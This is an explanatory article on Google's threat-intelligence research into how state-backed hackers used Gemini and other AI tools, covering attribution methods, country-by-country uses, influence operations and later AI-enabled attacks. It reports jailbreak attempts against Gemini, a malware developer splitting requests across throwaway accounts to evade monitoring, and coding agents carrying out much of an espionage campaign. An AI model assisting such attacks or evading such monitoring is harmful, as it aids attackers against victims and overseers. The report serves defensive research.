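# Shane Huntley on state-backed hackers' use of generative AI

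## Shane Huntley's work and how Google tracks state-backed hackers

Shane Huntley is the chief technology officer of Google Threat Intelligence, which investigates hackers. He also co-founded Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG), which tracks government-backed attacks on Google and its users. In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence published a study of how government-backed hackers were using Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. It judged that AI had helped the hackers do familiar tasks faster and in greater volume, but had not yet given them new capabilities.

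Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) drew on the prompts that hackers typed into Gemini, a kind of evidence that few people outside the AI companies have. It opens with the criticism that most discussion of hackers and AI had been confined to theoretical research, which does not necessarily match what hackers do. The strength of the prompts as evidence depends on how Google knew who wrote them, and that knowledge came from work that Huntley and others had been doing for well over a decade.

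### Huntley's career

Huntley joined Google in 2010 from the Australian government. His speaker biography for CYBERSEC 2023, a Taiwanese security conference, lists his last government post as technical director for "Network Exploitation Technology". OffensiveCon, another security conference, placed the job in the Australian intelligence community. Network exploitation usually means breaking into other people's networks to collect intelligence. He may well have known how attackers work before he moved to defense, though neither conference described what the job involved.

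He co-founded TAG at Google and led it for years. He was its director when Motherboard (2019) interviewed him for a podcast about what it called Google's "hacker hunting team". By 2023 the team was tracking more than 270 government-backed groups. In 2024 he gave a talk in Japan as senior director of the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the larger organisation that had absorbed TAG. In 2026 CYBERSEC listed him as chief technology officer and senior director of Google's threat intelligence organisation.

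Huntley has held other jobs since he led TAG, but people still often describe him simply as its head. Google probably contributes to this, since its author page for him has continued to give his title as "Senior Director Threat Analysis Group".

### TAG, Mandiant Intelligence and GTIG

TAG monitors Google's networks for criminal and government hacking groups. Motherboard noted that its purpose is more to protect Google's users than to sell intelligence. TAG can notice when a foreign intelligence service sends malicious emails to Gmail accounts or runs fake YouTube channels.

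Mandiant is a security company that Google bought in 2022. Organisations call in its staff after a break-in to work out what happened and remove the intruders. Its Mandiant Intelligence arm uses these cases to study particular hacking groups. Its analysts can therefore learn what hackers did inside a victim's network, even when Google's services played no part in the attack.

Google's *Fog of war*, Huntley's February 2023 article on the war in Ukraine, is an early example of the two teams combining their evidence, along with Google's Trust & Safety staff. Each team supplied figures that the other could not easily have produced. Google found that Russian government-backed attackers targeted users in Ukraine 250% more in 2022 than in 2020, and users in NATO countries over 300% more. Mandiant, through its emergency work, saw more destructive attacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022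 than in the previous eight years. The article also reported that Google had not seen an expected surge of attacks on critical infrastructure outside Ukraine. OffensiveCon's biography of Huntley describes TAG's work as fundamental to "separating reality from hype" about government-backed attacks, and the study of Gemini two years later had much the same aim.

GTIG, the organisation that combines TAG and Mandiant Intelligence, publishes Google's reports on the misuse of AI. It is easy to confuse with Google Threat Intelligence, a service for paying customers that *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence* (Potti and Joyce, 2024) announced in May 2024.

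TAG and Mandiant had each built a tracking system with its own names for hacking groups, and these systems stayed separate after the teams merged. GTIG began to roll out a single set of names only in July 2026, as described in Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). Each new name has two words, and the second usually gives the country: CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and RELIC for Russia. A Russian group that had gone by both APT28 and FROZENLAKE became LAKE RELIC, and the Iranian group APT42, which figures prominently in the January 2025 study, became CALANQUE ION. Google cautioned that one company's "group" rarely matches another's exactly, because no two organisations see the same part of the threat.

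### The terms and the stages of an attack

Google uses the term "advanced persistent threat" (APT) for government-backed hacking. In its January 2025 study, the term covers both espionage and destructive attacks on computer networks, and an APT group is a team that does this work for a government. Influence operations are deceptive, coordinated attempts to sway online audiences, for instance with "sockpuppet" accounts, in which one operator poses as many unconnected people. A government may sponsor both APT groups and influence operations, but Google counted and described their use of Gemini separately.

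Phishing is sending a deceptive message to get someone to hand over a password or open a harmful file. Malware is malicious software. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that has no fix yet, so even people who install every update are exposed. Flaws that are already public are less valuable to attackers because they mostly work against people who have been slow to update.

To sort what the hackers asked Gemini about, Google used a seven-stage scheme of an attack. Suppose a group wants to read a defence ministry's email:

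1. **Reconnaissance:** the group finds out who works at the ministry and what systems it runs.
2. **Weaponization:** it prepares the malware or other tool.
3. **Delivery:** it gets the tool to the target, often by phishing.
4. **Exploitation:** the tool takes advantage of a flaw, or of a careless click, to run on one of the ministry's machines.
5. **Installation:** the group gives itself a lasting foothold there.
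6. **Command and control:** it sends instructions to the compromised machine from a distance.
7. **Actions on objectives:** it does what it came for, in this case copying the email.

Much of the work comes after the intruders have compromised the first machine. They usually have to move from there to others (lateral movement), obtain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation) and get the data out (exfiltration) without setting off the ministry's alarms. Many of these steps look like ordinary system administration. When Google assigns a Gemini request to a stage of an attack, it means that a group asked about something useful at that stage, not that Gemini carried out the stage or that an attack followed.

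### How GTIG made the January 2025 study

Before anyone looked at a prompt, GTIG was already tracking government-backed hacking groups and their infrastructure through what Google calls "a wide variety of technical signals". Google does not list the signals because hackers could use the list to avoid detection. Such signals typically include the servers, web domains and email accounts that a group reuses.

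GTIG then compared those signals with activity on Google's own platforms, including Gemini. When use of the chatbot matched a group the analysts already knew, they could attribute the prompts to that group. Because this identification did not depend on the content of the prompts, Google could study requests that would look harmless from anyone else.

In the third step, GTIG's analysts reviewed the prompts with the help of a large language model, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots such as Gemini. The analysts wanted to know how the groups were using AI in their operations, and whether any of that use was a new or unique attack or abuse technique. Google has not published how it divided the work between the analysts and the model, or how often the model made mistakes.

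The analysts also interpreted a group's prompts using what they already knew about the group. One Chinese group asked for help with Impacket, a toolkit for working with network protocols that many people use innocently. Google concluded that this group's purpose was malicious because of who the group was. That reasoning is sound, but an analyst who knows that a user works for a hacking team may see an attack in every question about Windows. GTIG does not seem to have gone that far. It classed most of the limited use by Russian APT groups as apparently benign, and in at least one Chinese case it said that the user's objective was unclear.

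Because GTIG's method starts from known groups, it would miss a team that GTIG had never come across, or a known team that opened a Gemini account with no link to its usual infrastructure. Huntley had raised the general worry in the 2019 podcast, speaking of "some actor that's going to come for us that I don't know about". The most careful hackers are probably the most likely to be missed, and they may also have the most interesting uses for AI. I see no way to estimate from the published study how many it missed.

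The study covered the Gemini web application, which people use through a browser. Google's report refers only to "the period of analysis", but a spokesperson told the trade publication TechTarget that the research ran over the course of 2024 (*Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*). GTIG found APT groups from more than 20 countries using the application. It published some proportions, such as one country's share of the prompts from influence operations, but no totals, so readers cannot tell whether a share represents dozens of prompts or many thousands.

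The restriction to the web application is important because hackers can also use other companies' chatbots, or run a freely available model on their own machines, where no company sees the prompts. Google also commented on other tools, including AI services that North Korean hackers had visited and "uncensored" chatbots sold in criminal forums, but these observations are secondary to the main data. A study of browser conversations is also unlikely to reveal malware that calls an AI model while it runs, since such software would normally contact the model directly. GTIG used more sources for its later reports. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's incident response work and GTIG's own research as well as data from Gemini.

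Google was also investigating its own product. In the same report, it measured the misuse of Gemini and vouched for Gemini's safeguards. Outsiders cannot check either claim against the prompts, which remain private. The closest they can come is to compare the findings with other companies' experience. Alex Delamotte and Sergey Shykevich, of the security firms SentinelOne and Check Point, both told TechTarget that the findings matched what they had seen.

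### Who speaks for the findings

The report's "About the Authors" page describes the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) and names no individual. Huntley is not named anywhere in the report.

The press coverage from that week does not attribute the judgement to Huntley either. Volz and McMillan, writing in the Wall Street Journal on 29 January 2025, attributed the findings to "Google's cyber-threat experts". Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* attributes the main conclusion to "the Google team". Lazzaro (2025), in *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks*, written for Fortune, quoted only the report. TechTarget carried a collective statement from GTIG, and the only Google executive it quoted by name was Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, who had written a separate blog post on the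 same day.

There is no quotation from Huntley on the judgement, so it is attributable only to GTIG, where he is a senior leader. His recorded remarks on AI from around that time are instead about whether it will help defenders more than attackers. According to Nikkei Asia's *Google's Approach to Security in the Age of AI*, he told the audience of his 2024 talk that he tended to be optimistic.

Other people at Google have since presented the group's findings under their own names. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, restated the January result in November 2025, when Google (2025) reported in an update that some attackers had begun using AI for more than productivity gains. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, presented the next report in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Hultquist, 2026). The reports themselves still carry only the group's name, up to and including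 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026.

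## What state-backed groups used Gemini for

In 2024, government-backed hackers mostly used Gemini for ordinary research, writing and programming. They fixed code, translated text, read about organisations they might attack and looked up publicly known software flaws. Google found requests related to every stage of an attack.

Its January 2025 study describes four countries in detail:

| Country | APT groups using Gemini | Main uses by APT groups | Influence groups using Gemini |
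|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Phishing text, research on defence organisations and experts, known software flaws | 8 |
| China | More than 20 | Scripts and troubleshooting, often for networks they had already entered; research on targets | 3 |
| North Korea | 9 | Research on targets, help with malware and scripts, job applications | None reported |
| Russia | 3 | Rewriting and explaining existing code | 4 |

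China had the most APT groups using Gemini, but Iran's APT groups used it more.

### Iran

Iranian APT groups asked about defence organisations, foreign governments, individual dissidents and the war between Israel and Hamas. One group researched satellite jamming and defences against drones, while others asked about jamming F-35 fighter jets and about Israel's missile defences. Much of this is ordinary intelligence work, since intelligence services collect public information whether or not they plan to hack anything.

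APT42 accounted for over 30% of Gemini use by Iranian APT groups. Ynet's *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* (2026) links it to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. APT42 specialises in phishing and used Gemini for most of the preparation for a phishing campaign. It researched individual policy and defence experts, wrote material on cybersecurity themes and tailored some of it to a US defence organisation. It also asked for translations in fluent English. Fluent English helps phishers because, as Google noted in February 2026, people have long relied on poor grammar and awkward phrasing to spot fake messages.

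APT42 also asked for a list of critical software flaws from 2023, and researched flaws in products from Mikrotik, Apereo and Atlassian. Google describes phishing as the group's focus, but then writes that "the majority" of the group's efforts concerned publicly known flaws. Perhaps "the majority" refers only to the group's technical research, but Google does not break the figures down.

APT42 asked Gemini for training material on how AI tools could be used by a "red team", which attacks an organisation's systems to test them. Google took this as a sign that APT42 was studying how to use generative AI in its own attacks.

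### China

Google compared the Chinese groups to IT administrators trying to streamline, troubleshoot or automate their work. One group wanted to install an Outlook add-in on every computer in a network without the users noticing. It also asked how to read Windows event logs remotely and how to find the addresses of the network's administrators.

Google judged that many of the Chinese groups' requests were for use in networks they had already broken into. An intruder could use a silently installed add-in to keep access, and an administrator's computer is an obvious next target.

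Other Chinese groups asked how to record passwords on a server that manages virtual machines, and why Chinese characters came out wrong in a file-sharing tool. One asked how to upload large files to OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, which could be a way to get stolen data out of a network or just to move large files.

The Chinese groups also used Gemini for research before attacks. They gathered the US government's network address ranges and looked for public information about US intelligence personnel. They asked for the domain names of targets, mostly government agencies, in eight countries.

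### North Korea

The nine North Korean groups used Gemini both to prepare attacks and, probably, to help people get jobs.

One group asked about companies in various industries and regions. It had previously tried to attack some of these organisations with phishing and malware, in campaigns that Google detected and disrupted. This is one of the few places where the study connects prompts with known operations.

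North Korean hackers also asked Gemini for code. One group asked several times for a program to record from a webcam. Gemini supplied multiple versions, and Google thought the group might have kept asking because it was frustrated with the answers. Another group wanted its software to detect when it was running on a virtual machine, and Gemini wrote short pieces of code for simple checks. Security analysts often open suspicious files on virtual machines to limit the harm they can do, and malware that detects one can hide its malicious behaviour from the analyst.

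One group used Gemini to draft cover letters and work proposals, ask about average salaries and look into jobs on LinkedIn. Google judged this was likely part of North Korea's scheme to place IT workers at foreign companies under false identities. The workers take freelance or full-time jobs, hide their locations and send their wages to the North Korean government. According to Google, the scheme involves thousands of workers and has affected hundreds of US-based companies.

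A chatbot could help an applicant with a false identity write convincingly in a foreign language, perhaps for dozens of jobs, and then keep up the correspondence. Google also found that North Korean IT workers had accounts on two writing tools, Monica and Ahrefs, and with Data Annotation Tech, a company that pays people to help train AI models. One suspected worker's profile photo resembled several different pictures on the internet, which suggested that someone had used software to make it.

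### Russia

The three Russian APT groups made little use of Gemini, and mostly for purposes that seemed benign. The clearest exception was a group that asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language, adding encryption to some code, and understanding how a piece of public malicious code worked.

Google said that it did not know why the Russians used Gemini so little, and offered three possible explanations:

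- They may have stayed off Western platforms so that Western companies could not monitor them.
- They may have used AI tools from Russian companies, or run models on their own machines.
- They may have preferred another Western company's models.

The first two explanations fit together well, while the third would mean that the hackers were not especially worried about Western monitoring. There is a little evidence for the second. Russian influence groups, which did use Gemini, asked it about building chatbots and about tools for working with language models. Google thought this might show an interest in running AI on infrastructure the groups controlled. But these groups were not the hackers, and they were evidently willing to use a Western chatbot in the meantime. The low figure for Russia is therefore weak evidence of how much Russian hackers used AI overall.

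### What Gemini refused

Gemini helped with common tasks, such as summarising, explaining and simple coding, and usually refused openly malicious requests. Some hackers tried to get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They copied these from public web pages and added a line or two about what they wanted, such as ransomware. Google reported that all these attempts failed.

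One APT group pasted a public jailbreak into Gemini with coding requests. Gemini gave the group code for converting text between formats, but refused to provide it in a second programming language. The group also tried a different jailbreak to get a tool for flooding a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session.

These failures are modest evidence that Gemini's safeguards work. The hackers used publicly available prompts, which Google could also find, and when those failed they mostly reworded the request or sent it again. Google saw no original or persistent attempts, so the study cannot show how well Gemini would resist a determined expert.

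Requests for help attacking Google's own products also failed. Hackers asked about phishing Gmail users, stealing data from the Chrome browser and getting past the checks on new Google accounts. The Chinese group APT41 tried to learn about the systems Gemini runs on but got only publicly available details.

Gemini edited and translated text for APT42 and wrote virtual-machine checks for a North Korean group. Both could be of some use in an attack, though neither is dramatic. Google says of the attempts to abuse its products that Gemini produced nothing that could plausibly have helped a malicious campaign succeed. Given these two examples, that would be hard to accept as a description of the whole study.

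Refusals have limited effect here, because a request for a fluent translation looks the same whoever sends it. To stop a known group from getting that kind of help, Google has to recognise the user and close the account.

### Influence operations

Iran was also the heaviest user of Gemini for influence operations, accounting for three quarters of all prompts from influence groups. Its operators often translate and rework existing articles. They asked Gemini to make text sound like a native English speaker wrote it, and to rewrite a passage on immigration and crime in a particular style. They also asked for catchy video titles in English and Farsi, text that would rank well in search engines, and a report critical of Bahrain.

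Half of the Russian use came from a group Google calls KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which is linked to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government. About 40% came from people connected with organisations that the late Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled. The Russian groups mostly did general research on subjects from the war in Ukraine to the features of online services. They also translated text, rewrote headlines and planned social media campaigns.

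These campaigns use many languages, so the demand for translation is not surprising. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) describes one Russia-linked campaign that published in Armenian, Indonesian, Farsi and Russian, and another that used Romanian, Polish, French, German and Russian. The bulletin's entries for these campaigns do not mention AI, but translation on that scale would be slow and expensive without it.

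Google also had evidence from outside Gemini. In 2024, a pro-Russia operation called CopyCop ran websites that posed as American and European news outlets. Some of its stories contained leftover data showing that someone had told a language model to rewrite genuine news articles with a political slant.

### DRAGONBRIDGE and its AI news presenters

The pro-China group DRAGONBRIDGE is the most prolific influence group that Google tracks, and it accounted for about three quarters of the China-linked influence activity on Gemini. Most of its prompts were general research about the features of social media platforms and about current events and politics, especially in the United States and Taiwan. It asked Gemini to write articles or other content in only a handful of cases.

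DRAGONBRIDGE had been more ambitious with other AI tools. Mandiant had been finding AI-generated images in influence operations since 2019, and by 2022 DRAGONBRIDGE had moved on to video, using a commercial AI service to create fictional news presenters for YouTube videos. The likely appeal is that a synthetic presenter can make a propaganda channel look like a news programme without a studio or an actor. The group was still using AI-generated video in 2024, but Google found that the group's AI videos and images had not brought significantly higher engagement from real viewers.

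Google does not explain why it chose that measure, but the likely reason is that an influence operation cannot succeed without an audience. The number of videos would not show whether an operation has one, especially now that AI makes videos cheap to produce. Total views and comments could also be misleading, because operators can use fake accounts to promote their own work. Engagement from real people is probably the closest a platform can get to measuring an audience, although someone can watch a video, or even comment on it, without believing it.

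The finding is limited because Google published no viewing figures and removed the channels as soon as it discovered them, so some of the videos may have had little time to find an audience. Google also compared engagement with and without AI, which shows only that the presenters made no significant difference. People may still have watched the videos.

Meta applies a similar test to influence operations on its own platforms, and in August 2026 it reported one that had done better than most. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a campaign whose fake meme accounts on Instagram had about 79,400 followers. Meta judged its reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited", whereas state-backed campaigns have typically had little of either. AI may have helped, but its use alone cannot explain why this campaign did better,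 because Meta finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, including the many that attract almost no one.

Engagement figures can also miss part of the audience. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), Jessica Brandt discusses a fake video, linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It appeared in October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its false claims to users. Someone who got the story from a chatbot would not be counted as a viewer of the video, and might trust the story more than if it had come from an unknown account.

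### What GTIG reported in 2026

GTIG's 2026 reports describe influence groups that were getting better at using AI, though this had not greatly changed what they could achieve. In February, Google said the groups were still using Gemini for research, writing and translation, and had also asked for help with coding. It had not seen them successfully automate their campaigns. Operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters.

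GTIG had not found public use of the content these groups made with Gemini. This is only slightly reassuring, because an operator can edit or translate a text before publishing it, which may make it hard to match with the original conversation.

The May report reached the same conclusion, but influence groups now seemed to be having more success in building software for their own work, and they were making more use of AI-generated narration. Google gave an example from a pro-Russia campaign called Operation Overload, which it found by monitoring the open internet. The campaign took journalists' genuine video reports and added new footage, with a voiceover that closely matched the journalist's voice. Google suspected AI voice cloning. The campaign had long used the branding of well-known media organisations in its fake videos, and the imitated voices made the videos more convincing.

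In *The Bear Necessities*, GTIG's June study of pro-Russia influence activity, Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026) reported that the groups behind it were increasingly using AI for planning, research and content. They also thought the Kremlin probably sees influence operations as cost-effective. If so, AI could make these operations more attractive to Russia by making them cheaper, even if they don't reach a larger audience.

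According to Ynet's account of the September report, Iranian operators asked language models to write detailed instructions for image generators, specifying the lighting, camera angle and skin texture, so that their fake people would look like real photographs. They also told the models to write as specialists, such as energy-market analysts or experts in psychological warfare. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that GTIG saw gains in translation, content and fake personas but no major advance, and had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. GTIG had reported a larger change in hacking, where attackers were using AI-enabled malware by November 2025.

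In a July report on Iran, the security company Recorded Future (2026) gave more weight to AI's effect on influence operations. It agreed that AI had very likely sped up what Iran could already do and had not created new capabilities. But it saw the clearest strategic benefit in information warfare, where AI let Iran quickly produce propaganda that resonated widely. This does not necessarily contradict GTIG, since a government can reach more people during a war by doing familiar things faster. Still, it suggests that DRAGONBRIDGE's poor results with AI presenters are not a safe guide to how other campaigns will do.

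## Productivity gains and new capabilities

In January 2025, Google judged that government-backed groups using Gemini were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". AI let them "move faster and at higher volume", but current language models on their own were "unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities".

Google's judgement was about the chatbots of 2024, not what hackers might gain from later AI. New models and agentic systems, which can carry out a chain of steps with little human direction, were appearing all the time, and GTIG expected hackers to adopt them.

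### What Google denied

AI might help an attacker in at least four ways, and Google did not deny all of them:

| What AI might provide | Example | Google's position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A hacker fixes a script in minutes instead of an afternoon | Hackers were getting this |
| Volume | A group writes to 200 targets instead of 20 | Hackers were getting this |
| A skill that this attacker lacked | A group with no fluent English speaker writes convincing English | Less skilled hackers were getting some of this |
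| A technique that nobody had | A group breaks into computers in a way no one has used before | Google saw no sign of this |

Speed and volume are productivity gains, and a technique that nobody had before is a new capability for anyone. Improvements in skill are harder to classify. Google described AI as "a learning and productivity tool" for less skilled hackers, which could help them build tools more quickly and take up existing techniques. But a hacker who takes up a technique they could not use before has gained a new capability, even if the technique is well known.

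Google seems to have used "novel" to mean new to the world. GTIG told TechTarget that the groups had been researching "existing and previously published techniques". In April 2025, Sandra Joyce described the finding as hackers carrying out existing phases of an attack more efficiently. Google's broader-sounding statement in the January study, that it had not seen hackers "expand their capabilities", was in a passage about attacks on its own products.

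Google did not rule out that some hackers could do things with AI that they could not do without it, and it probably did not mean to when it said "no new capabilities".

### How much a productivity gain can matter

Suppose a group trying to get into a ministry's network has time to write 20 tailored phishing messages to ministry staff. If each message has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of victims is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. With a chatbot, the group writes 200 messages of the same quality, which raises the expected number to 200 × 0.01 = 2 without any new technique.

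Sending more messages could turn an operation that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed, because a spy may need only one way in. If each message independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one victim is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 messages. With 200, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The constant success rate is the most doubtful assumption. The group presumably writes to its most promising targets first, and a ministry that receives 200 suspicious emails is more likely to notice and warn its staff. Better English, however, might raise the rate. With these numbers, the rate would have to fall to 0.1% before the expected number of victims returned to its original level.

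Google's Kent Walker wrote in *AI and the future of national security* that because the study found hackers had not developed novel capabilities, "the defenders are still ahead — for now". That may have been true, but it does not follow from the finding. Attackers can gain ground just by launching more attacks, and the study did not measure whether more of their attacks were succeeding.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) takes a more useful approach to productivity gains. It looks for the bottlenecks in an attack, using Mandiant's records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of the resources each phase requires, and then considers whether AI could automate or simplify the difficult phases. A tenfold saving on an already easy phase may achieve very little, while a smaller saving at a bottleneck could allow many more attacks.

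### The comparison with hacking toolkits

Google compared skilled hackers' use of generative AI to their use of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made attack code, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for controlling computers after a break-in. Security professionals use both to test their clients' defences, and hackers use them in real attacks.

The comparison supports Google's judgement, because these toolkits mostly package known techniques. In TechTarget, Alex Delamotte of SentinelOne similarly compared hackers who get harmless-looking code from a model to red teams that save time with open-source projects.

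Google's comparison of generative AI to Metasploit is less reassuring than it may sound, because a toolkit supplies missing skills as well as saving time. Someone with Metasploit can exploit a flaw without knowing how to write the exploit. Google made the comparison only for skilled hackers, but unskilled ones may have more to gain.

AI also differs from a toolkit in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Defenders can learn to detect what is in a toolkit, but a language model can write different code each time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to disguise Chisel, a known tool, so that Microsoft's antivirus software would not detect it. Claude Code also wrote a substitute that used none of Chisel's code libraries. Defenders benefit because the company behind a chatbot can watch what people ask and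 refuse to help, whereas a hacker can run Metasploit in private.

### Testing the argument

Google did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. GTIG observed how the groups used Gemini.
2. The groups asked for help with ordinary tasks.
3. Gemini refused the openly harmful requests.
4. Therefore, AI had not given the groups new capabilities.

This is quite good evidence that Gemini's web application did not give a new technique to the groups that GTIG recognised, but it is much weaker evidence about AI and hackers in general.

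GTIG's main evidence was what the groups typed into Gemini, but hackers also use other models. Google had detected the North Korean group APT43 visiting several other public AI tools but could not tell what the group wanted from them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to debug a surveillance tool that seemed to run on a Meta model. Its June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covers accounts tied to two Chinese APT groups that wanted help setting up models such as DeepSeek locally. By October, OpenAI was finding more and more attackers who appeared to use several models. A careful group could do its routine work on a monitored chatbot and keep anything sensitive on its own machines.

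So the absence of new techniques from Gemini's records is weak evidence that they were absent elsewhere, and its strength depends on how much of the hackers' activity GTIG could see. For example, using numbers that are also invented, if you thought there was a 20% chance that some group had used AI to develop a new technique, and that GTIG would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing it, then learning that GTIG saw nothing would lower your estimate only to about 16%. If GTIG would have had a nine-in-ten chance of seeing it, your estimate would fall to about 2%.

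The lack of totals adds to the difficulty. Percentages are enough to show what most groups did, but a single case would be enough to show a new capability. Without knowing how many prompts GTIG examined, it is hard to judge how surprising the absence of such a case is. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* refers to over 12,000 real-world attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which gives some idea of the scale, but this figure and the January study may not cover the same prompts.

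The groups' requests do seem to have been ordinary, but a series of ordinary requests can produce a harmful program. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, asked for one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. Many of those conversations would have looked like routine debugging, but the finished program could steal passwords and hide from antivirus software. A single conversation may therefore reveal little about what someone is building. OpenAI concluded that the developer was trying to work faster and that the malware's abilities were "not particularly novel", so this case fits Google's judgement.

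If hackers failed to get new capabilities because Gemini refused to help, the finding is mainly about Gemini's safeguards, and a model without them might have given a different result. Google itself found criminals advertising such models, under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT. The conclusion about generative AI in general would be stronger if Gemini had complied with every request and hackers had still gained no new capabilities.

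### What other companies had found

Google's best reply is its statement that its findings were "consistent with those of our industry peers". If hackers had been developing new techniques on other companies' chatbots, those companies would have had a fair chance of noticing.

The first such reports came in February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the same five groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Iranian group drafted phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it controlled, and asked how to disable antivirus software. The North Korean group looked for experts on its country's nuclear programme. The Russian group, which overlaps with APT28, researched satellites and radar. Its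 use of OpenAI's models gives some support to Google's suggestion that Russian hackers may have preferred another Western company's models.

Microsoft concluded that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". OpenAI said the activity was consistent with its earlier tests with outside experts, in which GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond those of publicly available tools without AI.

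The Microsoft and OpenAI reports should not count as two separate confirmations, because Microsoft identified the groups' activity and passed the information to OpenAI. Google's question was not new either. Microsoft said it had not yet seen particularly "novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques", and eleven months later Google used the same eight words to describe what it had been looking for. Microsoft and Google agreed partly because they had applied the same high standard.

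In February 2025, OpenAI reported on accounts that might belong to North Korean hackers. The users wanted help with code for guessing the passwords of remote computers, and with phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI concluded that its models had either refused or provided nothing new. Using ChatGPT may even have hurt the users, because while debugging they revealed web addresses where they kept malicious files, and antivirus companies can now detect those files.

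In its June report, OpenAI similarly found no evidence that its models had given the two Chinese groups anything they could not have obtained from public sources. This is a demanding test, since a patient person can learn almost any published technique from public sources, and a chatbot is often useful because it saves time and effort. One user was also researching a more ambitious use, a loop in which a language model would read the results of a network scan, write the next commands, and then use their output to write more. OpenAI does not say whether the loop worked.

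Agreement among AI companies is limited evidence, because none of them can see hackers who avoid all monitored chatbots. Security companies have a different source of evidence because they study malware and break-ins. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told TechTarget that his company was not yet seeing "sophisticated or previously unseen malware" made with AI. His statement probably supports Google's assessment better than another set of chatbot records would, although investigators cannot always tell whether AI helped to write a program.

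### When the skill is new to the attacker

In August 2025, Anthropic instead concluded that AI was lowering the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. Some of its cases involved criminals with no stated link to a government. One used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and extort them, potentially affecting at least 17 in a month. Another, in the UK, sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not have written its encryption without Claude.

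Anthropic also described a hacker, probably working for China, who used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam. This person used it for 12 of the 14 types of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies. The hacker already had broad technical expertise, so this looks like a large productivity gain.

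North Korea's IT workers are hard to place in the distinction between productivity gains and new capabilities. Google had seen them use AI to write cover letters. OpenAI had seen people in what looked like the same scheme use its models to do the work once hired, and to invent excuses for avoiding video calls. Anthropic concluded that the workers could not do their jobs without AI. They did not seem able to write code, fix problems or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job.

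North Korea used to train such workers for years at its leading universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic (2025) wrote that AI had removed this limit and called the result "a fundamentally new phase" for the scheme.

Whether AI has provided a new capability depends on whose capability is meant. For a worker who could not program, holding a programming job is a new capability. The North Korean government was already placing trained programmers abroad, so for it the change is closer to running the same scheme with more workers. None of this contradicts Google's judgement in the sense Google seems to have intended, because programming is not new to the world.

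This may be why companies described similar behaviour so differently. According to Scripps News, OpenAI's Michael Flossman told reporters in October 2025 that the cases his company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

Anthropic's evidence is also less conclusive than its language suggests. It inferred what the workers could not do from what they asked, but competent programmers often ask chatbots to explain code. Some of the questions are stronger evidence. Anthropic's published examples, which it simulated, include one about how to use Outlook and another about the meaning of a smiling face made of punctuation marks. Banning the accounts could have tested Anthropic's claim, because workers who depended on Claude should have started to struggle unless they switched to another chatbot, but Anthropic did not report what happened to them.

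## Later attacks and the balance between attackers and defenders

By late 2026, hackers were using AI in ways that Google had not seen in 2024. Some of their malware called an AI model while it ran, and in some attacks AI did most of the work. Attackers still gained mainly speed and volume, but some seem to have acquired skills they had lacked, and a few techniques were new to everyone.

| Case | Reported | What AI seems to have added |
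|---|---|---|
| APT28's PROMPTSTEAL malware | November 2025 | A technique new to anyone, but of modest value |
| An Iranian group's move to writing its own malware | November 2025 | Probably a skill new to the attacker |
| A Chinese espionage campaign run largely by Claude | November 2025 | Speed and volume, from a way of running attacks that was new to anyone |
| APT45's checks of known software flaws | May 2026 | Volume |
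| A criminal zero-day exploit | May 2026 | Possibly a skill new to the attacker |
| A mass theft of login credentials in under six hours | September 2026 | Speed and volume |
| Comparing software before and after an update | November 2026 | Speed |

### AI-enabled malware

On 5 November 2025, Google reported that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying new AI-enabled malware. It described five malware families. GTIG had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

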